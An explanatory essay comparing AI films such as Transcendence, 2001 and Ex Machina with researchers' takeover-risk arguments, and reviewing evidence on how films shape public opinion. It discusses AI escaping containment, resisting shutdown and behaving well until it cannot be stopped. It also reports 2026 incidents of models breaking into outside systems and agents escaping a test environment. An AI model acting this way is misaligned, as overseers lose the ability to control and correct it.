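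Over the next two years the upload builds a research centre in a desert town and develops nanotechnology, swarms of microscopic machines that rebuild matter. The swarms cure diseases, heal injuries and clean up pollution. They also let the upload control the people it has healed, which frightens Evelyn. The government and RIFT join forces, and Evelyn agrees to carry a computer virus into the centre in her own body. The upload recognises the trap and accepts the virus anyway. The upload and Evelyn both die, and the internet and the world's electronics stop working. Afterwards it appears that the upload had only wanted to repair the environment, as Evelyn had once hoped AI would.

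### What the film takes from the debate, and what it adds

The upload's escape clearly comes from the literature on AI risk. Vice's *The Pop Singularity of ‘Transcendence’* compares it with the "AI box" experiment, in which people act out an AI's attempts to get past its human gatekeepers, and with the "Busy Child" scenario in James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*. Vinge's prisoner, who offers helpful advice in return for freedom, is an older version of the same idea. In the film, the gatekeeper is a widow who believes she is talking to her husband and is easily persuaded.

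The film also shows a machine that becomes more capable very quickly once it has more computers to run on, though its scenario is milder than some that researchers discuss. The longest serious treatment of the film's ideas is *Film Review*, by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Baum (2014) calls the upload's rise "a fairly soft takeoff", and many commentators expect real systems to become more powerful than this one.

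The film also borrows two more ideas, both about the decision to switch such a machine on. The first is haste. Will is dying, so Evelyn has no time to test the upload, and the break-in then forces her to put it online untested. Baum compares this with competition between AI developers, where a group that expects the first powerful system to dominate has a reason to launch before it is ready. The second is that the decision may be irreversible. Evelyn and her allies change their minds and manage to reverse it only because the upload lets them. A real system might not allow that, and Baum concludes that society would have to get such decisions right the first time.

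The film's contribution is mostly its portrayal of the machine. Because an uploaded person has a person's motives, the characters spend their time on whether the machine is still Will. Researchers who worry about takeover ask instead whether training has given a system the goals its makers intended. *Transcendence* covers three steps of the four-step argument by showing a machine that pursues goals (step one), gathers resources (step three) and is able to win (step four). It has almost nothing on misalignment (step two), and its ending suggests that the upload's goals were fine all along. A viewer could follow every scene without learning why an AI built by well-meaning people might pursue the wrong goals.

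The film also links the danger of AI to consciousness. In a running joke, people ask a machine to prove that it is self-aware, and it asks them to prove the same. Baum takes the question seriously because whether an AI can feel affects whether its existence is a good thing. But an AI's ability to take over doesn't depend on whether it can feel.

The film's nanotechnology also comes from real speculation, but the film treats it as close to magic. Vice traces the swarms to the "gray goo" worry, in which self-copying machines use up the planet as raw material. It also suggests this may be the first science-fiction film to present the singularity as Kurzweil imagines it, with AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology combining to defeat death. The AI entrepreneur Barney Pell wrote at the time that the film's self-organising particles might well violate the laws of physics.

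The virus, which Max and RIFT build from the upload's source code, is the weakest part. Vice gives two reasons why it would fail. People who build AI often can't read its inner workings, so having the code would not tell them how to break it. And a machine that had been rewriting itself for two years would no longer run on the code Max and RIFT had. The first reason still holds, because modern AI models consist of billions of learned numbers that their own developers only partly understand. Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, also judged parts of the technology unworkable, but thought the basic premise of superhuman AI quite possible.

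### Poor reviews and a small audience

According to The Numbers' *Transcendence (2014)*, the film took $103.0 million worldwide on a production budget of $100 million. Other estimates put the budget as high as $150 million. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket money and marketing costs extra, so the film lost a lot of money even on the lower figure. Only $23.0 million came from the home market. Nearly half of that came in the opening weekend, and takings fell 61 percent the next weekend, which usually means early viewers aren't recommending a film.

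On Rotten Tomatoes, 19 percent of critics and 37 percent of audience members approved of *Transcendence*. In its magazine Sight & Sound, BFI (2014) complained of "vast plot holes" and confused politics. The New Atlantis's reviewer thought the film laid out the ideas of AI, nanotechnology and uploading, though in a cartoonish way, and advised readers to go for a walk instead. Others admired the film, including Richard Roeper of the Chicago Sun-Times, who gave it an A.

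The reviewers also disagreed about what the film was for or against. The BFI's critic thought it ended up taking the terrorists' point of view, and The New Atlantis found that it made the technologies look "creepy and dangerous". But the singularity enthusiast Nikola Danaylov (2014, *Transcendence*) was pleasantly surprised to find a Hollywood film with the message that frightening technology isn't necessarily bad. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* suggests that this ambiguity put off audiences used to clear heroes and villains. That is a guess, and bad word of mouth about the plot would explain the box office just as well. If critics took opposite lessons from the film, though, ordinary viewers probably did too, and any changes of opinion would partly have cancelled out.

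### Were the characters wrong to destroy the upload?

Baum enjoyed the film and uses it to discuss decisions that people might really face, such as who should develop AI. In the film, Will and Evelyn refuse public money, while a colleague runs his group at a national laboratory. In an earlier survey by Baum and colleagues, AI experts tended to think that harmful AI was most likely to come from the US military or an open-source project. They were less worried about private companies, which built the leading systems of 2026.

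Another question is whether a small violent group can reduce a risk like this. In the film, the group RIFT keeps making things worse. Its shooting leads to the upload, its break-in pushes the uploaded mind onto the internet, and its video meant to shock the public brings the uploaded mind new volunteers. Baum hopes that societies' existing peaceful ways of debating and regulating dangerous research will be good enough.

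By the end of the film, all the main characters agree that the upload must be shut down. In his review, Baum argues that whether they are right depends on whether the internet and other electronics are permanently lost.

If people never regain electronics, they can't settle other planets, and civilisation lasts at most about a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. With electronics, it could spread through space and last many orders of magnitude longer. The upload was already moving in that direction, it seemed to be conscious and happy, and nearly everything it had done was good. On these assumptions, destroying it gives up a fair chance of an enormous future for a small but certain one, and Baum concludes that the characters chose wrongly.

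If people can rebuild, destroying the upload causes some years of hardship but gives them time to think. Having lived through the episode, they would find the danger easy to imagine and would probably be more careful with the next AI, so in this case the characters chose rightly.

The first half of the argument depends less on trusting the upload than it may seem to. If the future would last a billion years without the upload and, as an illustration, a trillion with it, then a 1 percent chance of the longer future is worth ten billion expected years, ten times the certain billion. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a future under the upload could be worse than no future at all. The upload's record matters in judging that risk, and Baum's list of its good works does not include its power to control the people it heals. Good behaviour in the early years is also weak evidence,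 since a machine with bad aims would have strong reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

Most of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the loss of electronics is permanent, which the film leaves open. Permanent loss seems less likely, because the engineers who built the electronics are still alive, their books survive, and the film gives no clear reason why they couldn't start again. If they can, Baum's own reasoning favours the characters. However, neither half of the argument counts the people, possibly very many, who would die when hospitals, water supplies and food deliveries lost their electronics.

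Baum argues that Transcendence has public value because it helps people picture the risk. People tend to underestimate risks that have never materialised, because they can't picture them, and to overestimate them once they can. Baum adds that a film should therefore try to portray the risk accurately.

### The Hawking article

The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (1 May 2014), an article by four scientists, opens with the film. Hawking was the best-known physicist alive. Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only one who worked on AI. They used the film to get attention but asked readers not to judge the subject by it. With *Transcendence* in cinemas, they wrote, it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but this might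 be "our worst mistake in history".

They expected autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval. In the longer run, they saw no physical law against machines that compute better than brains do. They gave Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, adding that it might happen differently from the way it does in the film. Such a machine, they wrote, could outsmart financial markets and manipulate leaders. They argued that AI's impact depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they'll leave the lights on. They said hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

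This summarizes well why the subject matters, but it explains poorly how the harm would arise, because the four never said why a machine would work against people. Like the film, they left out misalignment. Even a careful reader would have learned that eminent scientists were worried without being able to say what they thought would go wrong.

The ideas didn't come from the film either. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes a talk he gave in November 2013 to a mostly retired audience at a London art gallery. He told them that superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last, and made the comparison with the aliens. The article's two most memorable lines therefore predate the film's release by at least four months. Tegmark was also already organising, and in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which the article named among the few places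 working on the problem. CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* lists Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which the article also named. The release of *Transcendence* determined when the article came out and gave it an opening line, but Hawking, Russell and Tegmark would very likely have published something similar without it.

The film drew journalists to Russell. While he was at a conference in Iceland in April 2014, National Public Radio asked him for an interview about *Transcendence*, which he had not yet seen. On 9 May he and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed uploading and the dangers of AI for almost 27 minutes in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). Ten days later he explained self-improving machines in The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014). The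 headline included the word "conscious" although Russell had not talked about consciousness in the passage on self-improvement, which suggests that the film's version of the problem was easier to promote than his.

The article spread to other outlets. The Huffington Post ran a nearly identical version, and Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* presented the argument to engineers, though its writer admitted to not having seen the film. Salon (2014) reported that Hawking discussed the article with John Oliver in June, as the first guest in a new interview series on Oliver's HBO comedy show. Hawking told Oliver that he would lose a fight with a robot and, according to Business Insider's *Physicist Stephen Hawking Demonstrates Perfect Comic Timing With John Oliver*, that an AI could improve its own design and "outsmart us all".

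The article's later effects are harder to establish. The World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015) reports that Russell drafted an open letter in January 2015 calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and that thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Some of the same people were behind the letter, and it had the same purpose as the article, but its signatories were mostly experts who already knew about AI. The article's most lasting part was its best line, which Hawking no longer needed the film to introduce by November 2017, when he told a technology conference in Lisbon that AI could be the biggest event in the history of our civilisation, or the worst (quoted in Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*).

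### How far could the film have moved opinion?

There seems to be no before-and-after survey of the film's viewers or the wider public, and no published study of search data or website traffic from April 2014. Search data would need careful interpretation because "singularity" is also a term in physics and mathematics, and someone who looks it up after seeing a trailer may only want to know what the film is about. The Monmouth poll on awareness of AI came a year later and has no earlier equivalent to compare it with.

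The size of the audience, however, limits how much the film could have raised public awareness. UCSF's *Transcendence*, an entry in a university database about smoking in films, puts American ticket sales at 2,817,908 by dividing the gross of $23,022,309 by an average ticket price of $8.17. That equals about 0.9 percent of the 2014 U.S. population. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the gross includes Canada, some people went twice, and IMAX tickets cost more than the average.

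Suppose a tenth of these viewers, about 282,000 people, changed their minds about AI in the same direction. Among roughly 245 million American adults, that would move national opinion by 0.12 percentage points, or about one respondent in a poll of 1,000. A typical poll of that size has a margin of error of 3 points either way. To tell a shift that small from chance, a pollster would have to survey about 1.5 million people before the film and another 1.5 million after it. Even if every viewer had changed their mind in the same direction, opinion would have moved by just over 1 point.

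People also watched the film at home. Disc sales came to $7.9 million, which at $15 each is about half a million copies, and television and streaming added an unknown number of viewers. A generous guess is that about 14 million Americans eventually saw it, five times the number who bought a ticket. If a tenth of them changed their minds, public opinion would shift by 0.6 percentage points, spread over years. Films about other dangers have reached far larger audiences, so the same calculation would allow for a much larger shift.

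The limit applies to beliefs, and less well to familiarity with the word "singularity", because many more people see a film's advertising than the film. One of the trailers won an industry award, which listed it under the title "Singularity". The film also earned 78 percent of its money outside the United States, including about $20 million in China, so most of its audience was abroad. And counting viewers doesn't capture the effect of a few influential people responding to a film in public, as Hawking and his colleagues did.

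### The other events of 2014

People who remember AI risk becoming a topic of conversation in 2014 may be thinking of events other than the release of *Transcendence*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, set out the argument about goals and control at length, including the step that the film and the article had both left out. Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers in August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

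The film came before all of these, but there is little sign that it caused them. Musk appeared in *Transcendence*, yet in August he pointed people to Bostrom. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* attributes the warnings by Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates to Tegmark's initiative at the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million. That account also leaves out the film, though it is probably too simple, since Business Insider had already mentioned a similar worry from Musk in June 2014.

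These warnings also had practical advantages over a two-hour thriller. A sentence from Hawking fits in a headline and is free to read, though it leaves out most of the argument. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, describes a debate on blogs and in the popular press in which both sides were caricatured and headlines promised either doom or a reprieve from it.

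## How do films portray AI, and how does that compare with what researchers fear?

Like most other films about dangerous AI, *Transcendence* never explains how an AI built by well-meaning people could end up with the wrong goals. These films tend to be better at showing a later step in the researchers' reasoning, in which a machine with a job to do resists shutdown. But their plots usually start with a machine that becomes conscious or hates people, and the case for worrying about AI takeover depends on neither.

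Taken together, films about AI are less gloomy than their reputation. The ones that large audiences have seen may be a different matter.

### How often does AI turn out badly on screen?

Andrew Maynard, who studies how societies handle new technologies, reviewed 169 films from 31 countries, dating from 1927 to 2026, in which AI is central to the plot. He published the results in *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (Future of Being Human, May 2026). Maynard linked 32 percent of the films to a dystopian future, 22 percent to a future much like the present with AI added, and 12 percent to gradual improvement. The dystopian share has fallen over time. Surprisingly, American films were the least dystopian of the five countries and regions he compared, even though many famous films about killer machines are American.

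Maynard admits that the categories are subjective and that the work is not yet good enough for a journal. He used Claude, an AI model, to help code the films, and calls it a "not-always-reliable research assistant".

The definition of dystopia matters more than either problem. Maynard used eight categories, and "dystopia" covers only futures in which people survive but suffer. Films in which machines defeat, replace or wipe out humanity belong to a separate category, "supersession". So a film that ends in human extinction, the outcome researchers fear most, can count towards the majority of films that are "not dystopian".

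The count also gives a little-seen independent film the same weight as a blockbuster. Suppose seven of ten AI films are hopeful or neutral and sell 1 million tickets each, while the other three are dystopian and sell 10 million each. Seventy percent of the films are not dystopian, but 81 percent of the tickets are for dystopian ones. Nobody seems to have done this calculation with real ticket sales. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) comes closest, with a small study of nine films that each had at least 200,000 user votes on IMDb. The live-action classics in that group lean dystopian. Nine films can't establish a proportion, but they fit the idea that the dystopian films are the popular ones.

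Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* covers many more films in much less detail. It uses a model trained to find films with an AI character among over 24,000 Wikipedia plot summaries and classify that character as a friend or a foe. The AI was a villain about half the time, and this share has stayed roughly constant for seventy years. AI characters now appear in nearly 15 percent of mainstream films.

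Half of films can have an AI villain while only a third are dystopian, because a villain can be defeated without lasting harm to the world. The villain share also suggests that the fall in dystopian films doesn't mean hostile machines are becoming less popular. But the article goes too far when it treats the result as a roughly 50 percent chance that AI will seek humanity's annihilation, since some villains, such as a murderous doll, may threaten only one family.

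Film AI also tends to have a body. *Untold AI* (2018), a series on the science-fiction design website Sci-fi Interfaces, surveyed films and television shows and found that about 74 percent of the AIs in them are robots. Of 108 different robots in 134 well-known science-fiction films, 74 have a humanoid body, and 68 of those 74 can interact with people almost as well as a person could. Of the 59 robots that work as servants or assistants, 49 stay loyal.

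In *The Terminator*, the AI that destroys civilisation is Skynet, a military computer network. Boyd points out in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* that audiences instead remember the robot with Arnold Schwarzenegger's face. A robot is easier to film than a network, but people who picture AI risk as a robot can easily conclude that software on a server is harmless.

Takeover is only one of the fears in stories about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work and fear becoming useless. They hope AI will satisfy their desires and fear they will stop needing one another. And they hope AI will give them power over others and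 fear it will turn on them. *Transcendence* fits the first pair, and *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, fits the third. Only the last fear is about an uprising, and even that fits poorly with what researchers describe, in which an AI harms people as a side effect of its work rather than by rebelling.

### Six film stories and the argument for takeover risk

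The researchers argue that a capable AI pursues goals and that training may give it the wrong ones. They add that it would have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with most goals, and that a capable enough system could succeed. The table compares this argument with six well-known stories, which are not a random sample.

| Film | What the AI wants | Why it turns on people | How it gains power | How people stop it |
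|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | To complete its mission | The astronauts plan to disconnect it | It already runs the ship, including life support | The last astronaut pulls out its memory units by hand |
| *The Terminator* (1984) and its 1991 sequel | To survive | It becomes self-aware and sees all people as a threat; in the sequel, its operators first try to shut it down | The military has put it in charge of nuclear weapons | A human resistance beats it in the future; in the sequel, the heroes destroy the research behind it |
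| *The Matrix* (1999) | To survive and have a source of energy | People went to war with the machines and blocked out the sunlight that powered them | It wins the war and keeps people in a simulated world | Nobody does, though one man learns to beat its agents |
| *Her* (2013) | To learn and to be close to people, and later to go beyond them | It doesn't; it outgrows them | It learns from thousands of conversations at once | Nobody does; it leaves |
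| *Ex Machina* (2014) | To get out of the building | Its maker keeps it locked up and plans to replace it | It persuades a visitor to help it escape | Nobody does |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | Control, and its own survival | The films barely explain this | It enters intelligence networks and takes over nuclear arsenals | The heroes use its source code and a piece of malware to trap it in one storage device |

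All six AIs pursue goals, so the first step is always present. The third is also popular with film-makers. ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), a guide to AI films by two Associated Press critics, describes how Skynet starts a nuclear holocaust after people try to "pull the plug". HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, refuses to let the astronaut Dave Bowman back inside because it considers the mission too important to let him jeopardize it. Skynet seems to want to live for its own sake. HAL gives the mission as its reason, which is closer to the researchers' version because a machine with no feelings could reason the same way.

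Films vary most on the last step. Skynet doesn't need cunning because people have already given it the weapons. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, has to persuade someone to let it out, much like Vinge's prisoner who offers the jailers helpful advice. Ava works out that the visitor is lonely and wants to rescue someone, then leaves him locked in the building once he is no longer useful. Nothing on screen suggests that Ava hates him. Of the six stories, this one best illustrates the indifference that researchers worry about.

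The second step, in which a system acquires the wrong goal, is mostly missing from these films. In *The Terminator*, Skynet's makers built it for defence, and the explanation for what went wrong is that it "got smart". The machines in *The Matrix* have their own goals from the start of the story. The Entity, the AI in the *Mission: Impossible* films, begins as a cyberweapon and later tries to take over the world, with little explanation of how it acquired that goal. *Ex Machina* does better, because Ava's maker, Nathan, set up the escape as a test and gave her strong reasons to try. She behaves as the test was designed to make her behave, and Nathan fails to contain her.

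### Why the wrong goal goes missing

Sci-fi Interfaces compared the lessons of AI films and television shows with 49 recommendations from several manifestos on AI, and found counterparts on screen for 22 of them. It warns that the matching rests on one person's interpretation. One of the 22 was the recommendation that an advanced AI's goals should match people's, so screenwriters do know about the problem, but they leave out the cause. Sci-fi Interfaces found that when the AI is the villain, it is often wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", such as inborn evil or a wish for revenge. Helpful robots are also good without explanation.

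This is partly because building software is dull to watch. The work is slow and mostly repetitive, and the result often doesn't look right until just before the end, so films that show development at all tend to squeeze it into a montage. But misalignment would arise during development. A realistic film might show people rating a chatbot's answers for months, marking the flattering ones slightly higher, without anyone noticing what the system was learning.

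Audiences and producers also influence each other. To viewers who know little about AI, a computer brought to life by a spilled drink seems about as plausible as an AI that tricks people into releasing it. Producers fund the films they think viewers will accept, and viewers then learn about AI from those films.

In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages from the plot synopses of 113 films by their vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27 percent of the classified text. Its typical words include "grab", "fire", "door", "shoot", "gun" and "run", which describe a chase but don't show why the machine is chasing anyone. The second largest group, with 22 percent, was about AI as a support to humanity and came mostly from *Star Wars*. The percentages measure amounts of text, so films with longer synopses count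 for more.

### What films add

Films most commonly add a moment when the machine becomes conscious. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. Sentience or emotion that appears out of nowhere was the tenth most common lesson in the Sci-fi Interfaces survey. Such a moment gives the plot a clear starting point, but it also ties the danger to consciousness. Viewers who learn this version may feel safe as long as experts agree that no machine is conscious, however capable machines become.

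Some films also portray AI as hating humans. In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, calls human beings a disease and the machines the cure. Eden contrasts this malice with the way people treat other species. Hunters who wanted the animals themselves drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. Eden also quotes Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose well-meaning programmers mistakenly give it the goal of making paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories without ill will towards anybody.

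In some films, the machine learns to love people. In *Terminator 2*, a boy teaches the reprogrammed robot the value of human life. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this the worst of the fictional ideas, though a comforting one. It implies that contact with people is enough to correct a machine's goals, so developers would not need to get those goals right.

In films, people also tend to stop the machines with a single off switch. Boyd sorted 157 films by outcome and found that people avert the threat in 81, the machines win in 20, and no such threat arises in the other 56. People therefore stop the machines in about four out of five films in which the machines threaten them. This is a fan's count on a blog that elsewhere gives the number of films as 61, so only the rough pattern deserves any weight. That pattern is believable because thrillers generally end with the hero winning.

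The *Mission: Impossible* films use almost the same plot device as *Transcendence*, a weapon made from the AI's own source code. A real off switch is plausible, since today's largest models run in data centres and the companies that operate them can cut the power. Cutting the power would be much less useful against a system that had copied itself to computers elsewhere, or one that behaved well until its operators depended on it. The heroes of these films always know when it is time to act, which would be the difficulty in either case.

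### Do films make the risk easier to dismiss?

People who work on AI risk have long complained that images from films hinder them. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalls that all the early press coverage of the institute's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it".

Eden makes the fullest version of the complaint, arguing that Hollywood has changed what people mean by "singularity", so that the word now suggests a war between humanity and an army of hostile robots. Eden calls these "pulp" singularities, not scientific hypotheses. Critics then attack a film's plot and believe they have answered the researchers, most of whom explicitly reject the idea of a robot uprising. Some critics have even attributed film plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from those plots.

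The logical point is sound. The machines in *The Matrix* would get very little power from farming human bodies, but that has no bearing on whether training can produce the wrong goals. Nor does good science in a film make the risk any more likely. The historical claim, that this confusion often derailed the debate, has less evidence. Eden cites two press articles in which critics attributed film plots to the wrong people, but there is no count of how often critics argue this way. Some critics also had better reasons for doubt, such as the slow progress of AI at the time. And scientists helped to create the association between films and AI risk. Hawking and his colleagues opened their 2014 article with *Transcendence*, an opening Eden mentions as an example of scientists using films to explain the singularity.

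Science-fiction images may also have the opposite effect. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, complain that researchers and companies exaggerate how close AI is to general intelligence, and that media images of robots threatening humanity are among the things that make such claims easier to believe. Their example is a widely shared paper that took patterns inside a language model as evidence that it had learned a map of the world. To challenge that claim, they extracted a rough map from a small, untrained network. They did not test whether films made people more willing to believe the paper. Both complaints could be right, since one viewer might conclude from *The Terminator* that the danger is made up and another that it is nearly here.

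In the films' defense, some of them explain the problem well. Eden excepts *2001* and *Ex Machina* from the criticism, and HAL's story is probably the best case. Early in the film, HAL boasts that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake or distorted information, a line quoted in KQED's *‘Open the Pod Bay Door, HAL’*. But HAL also has orders to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. *2001* leaves viewers to connect these facts, while its 1984 sequel, *2010*, explains that HAL's makers designed it to report accurately and officials then told it to lie. Killing the crew would remove both the threat to the mission and the need to lie about it. Each instruction makes sense on its own, and nobody intended them to lead HAL to kill.

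In September 2026, after a week of warnings from people inside AI companies, three National Public Radio journalists discussed killer AI in films in *Cineplexity* (Nadworny, Brumfiel and Detrow, 2026). They disagreed about which film fitted the moment. Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, chose *2001* and *Ex Machina* because both show unintended consequences of machines that people built with good intentions, although that description is generous to Nathan, who builds the robots in *Ex Machina* and keeps them locked up. Scott Detrow chose *The Terminator* and drew the lesson that an AI with too much power will seize control and kill people. Brumfiel's interpretation is close to the second step of the researchers' argument, which Detrow's omits.

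But a film can contain the right reasoning without viewers remembering it. ABC News's critics describe HAL as "maliciously" eliminating the astronauts. National Geographic describes a computer that thinks for itself and has its own agenda, and credits HAL with planting the idea that machines may become too intelligent and too human-like for people to control. HAL's death scene may partly explain this, because it makes it easy to remember HAL as a frightened person and forget the contradictory orders. As Bowman dismantles its brain, HAL pleads with him and says it is afraid, and The New World calls what follows a murder.

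An older story may be easier to remember correctly. Eden suggests the sorcerer's apprentice, which many people know from Disney's *Fantasia* (1940). Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water but can't make it stop. When he chops it up, the pieces become new brooms and keep carrying water. The flood happens because the broom does what Mickey told it to do, and he left out when to stop. The broom is not conscious and has nothing against him.

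### Did the AI incidents of 2026 resemble the films?

The AI models that broke into outside systems during tests in the summer of 2026 behaved more like the broom, or HAL, than like Skynet. By Anthropic's account, testers had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned. It did not find that the models had tried to hide what they were doing in those four cases, whereas HAL and Ava both hide what they are doing. The closest match may be the computer in *WarGames* (1983), which can't tell a game from a real nuclear war.

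The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment look more like *Ex Machina*, but mostly because they escaped. Ava wants to be free, whereas an agent could look for a way around a barrier just to finish a task. None of the incidents required an AI to become conscious or hold a grudge. Most films also leave out ordinary mistakes such as a badly configured test.

*The Terminator* does have one real counterpart in the human decision to let software control weapons. Skynet could start a war because the military had put it in charge of them. Explaining why the film had been on his mind, Detrow cited, among other examples, the growing use of AI to control drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Handing weapons to software is dangerous even if the software never develops a goal of its own, because it can make mistakes faster than people can correct them.

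Films may also affect how AI systems behave more directly. According to Future of Being Human, Maynard began counting films after Anthropic blamed dystopian science fiction for teaching its models to act "evil". Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. If Anthropic is right, an AI that acts like a film villain may partly be imitating one, so the resemblance would be poor evidence that screenwriters foresaw the danger.

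## Does watching films about AI change what people think of it?

Some people complain that killer-robot films make AI risk too easy to dismiss, and others that they make it too easy to believe. Both groups assume that films change what viewers think about real AI, and experts widely share that assumption. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named science fiction as the strongest influence on public perception, and their most common example was *The Terminator*.

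The evidence that watching films about AI changes what people think of it is weak. In several surveys, people who watch a lot of science fiction like AI and robots slightly more than other people do, but they may have liked technology before they saw the films. In experiments, pictures of film villains and reminders of films have changed opinions only in combination with a written warning or among devoted fans. Only one experiment seems to have shown people a whole film about an intelligent machine, and that machine was friendly, so the effect of a film like *The Terminator* on viewers' opinions of AI is still mostly unknown.

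### How a film could change someone's mind

Researchers mostly use two explanations. The first, cultivation theory, comes from research on television that George Gerbner and colleagues began publishing in the 1970s. According to the theory, people who see the same kind of portrayal for years come to believe that the real world resembles it. A regular viewer of crime dramas, for instance, may come to think that crime is more common than it is. Total viewing matters much more in this theory than any single film, so heavy viewers' beliefs should be closer than light viewers' to what is usually shown on screen. Gerbner counted all television together, but later researchers argued for looking at each genre separately, since someone can watch four hours of cooking programmes a day without seeing anything about robots.

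The other explanation is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?* compares it to being lost in a book, when people lose track of time, stop noticing their surroundings and may become less aware of themselves. *Empowering Stories* summarises Green and Brock's model, in which this state gives stories their persuasive power. Someone who is busy imagining the events and feeling for the characters has less attention left for objecting to the message. If this is right, a single film could be enough to change people's minds, and the viewers it absorbed most should change theirs most.

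Both explanations could be true. Cultivation could happen through one absorbing film after another, and people who enjoy being absorbed will watch more of them.

Cultivation theory is hard to test on AI because film AIs are villains only about half the time. Heavy viewers have seen HAL and the Terminator, but also R2-D2 and WALL-E. Researchers can attribute warmer attitudes among these viewers to the friendly robots or colder attitudes to the hostile ones after the fact, so the theory doesn't really predict either result. Even a frightening film also shows a technology working, which some viewers will find exciting. The horror film *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) made virtual reality look dangerous but still helped create enthusiasm for developing it.

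Viewers also keep fiction and fact apart to some extent. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read stories and then used information from them, some of it false, to answer questions about the real world. They did so less when the story had a fantastical setting than when it had an ordinary one. Viewers may therefore take fewer beliefs about the real world from a film with time travel than from a hospital drama.

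### Are people who watch science fiction more afraid of AI?

People who had seen more robot films tended to be less negative about robots in a study by Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*. The study asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen, and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. Nearly half answered at an event in London, where they had bought tickets without knowing that the film would be *Blade Runner*. The others answered online. The correlation between the number of films seen and negative attitudes was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in people's scores (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

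About half of the twelve films in the survey portray robots favourably, so their viewers' attitudes can be compared with those of people who saw the rest. People who had seen *WALL-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man* had slightly warmer attitudes towards robots than people who hadn't. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001* did not have measurably colder ones. This is some evidence against the idea that frightening films make people afraid of robots, though a survey of 287 people could easily miss a small effect of any one film.

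A more recent survey, from February 2024, covered mind uploading, as in *Transcendence*. Researchers asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction, whether they supported developing technology to upload human minds to a computer, and how likely they thought people were to develop it. The viewing scale had four levels, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up was associated with about 0.3 points more support on a scale from 0 to 4, so the most frequent viewers scored nearly a point higher than the least frequent, other things being equal. Total time spent watching films and television had no clear connection with people's answers, which is a reason to treat genres separately.

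Science fiction viewing did not directly predict whether people expected mind uploading to happen. Viewers who said they felt absorbed in science fiction were slightly more likely to expect it, but the researchers gave everyone who rarely watched the genre an absorption score of zero, so the score partly measures viewing too. People who closely followed science and technology news were more supportive of mind uploading and more likely to expect it, and these links were stronger than those with science fiction.

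In a nationally representative survey of 1,541 Americans, however, exposure to science fiction predicted greater fear of autonomous robots and AI. About 26 percent of respondents had a heightened level of this fear. People can both want and fear a technology, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the mind-uploading result. It is harder to reconcile with the survey by Riek and colleagues, who also measured negative attitudes and found fewer among people who had seen more films. The two surveys may differ because Riek and colleagues used a much less representative sample of London filmgoers and online volunteers.

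*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the best survey evidence, because Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues questioned the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Science fiction viewing was unrelated to people's support for AI in March and to any change in their support by the autumn.

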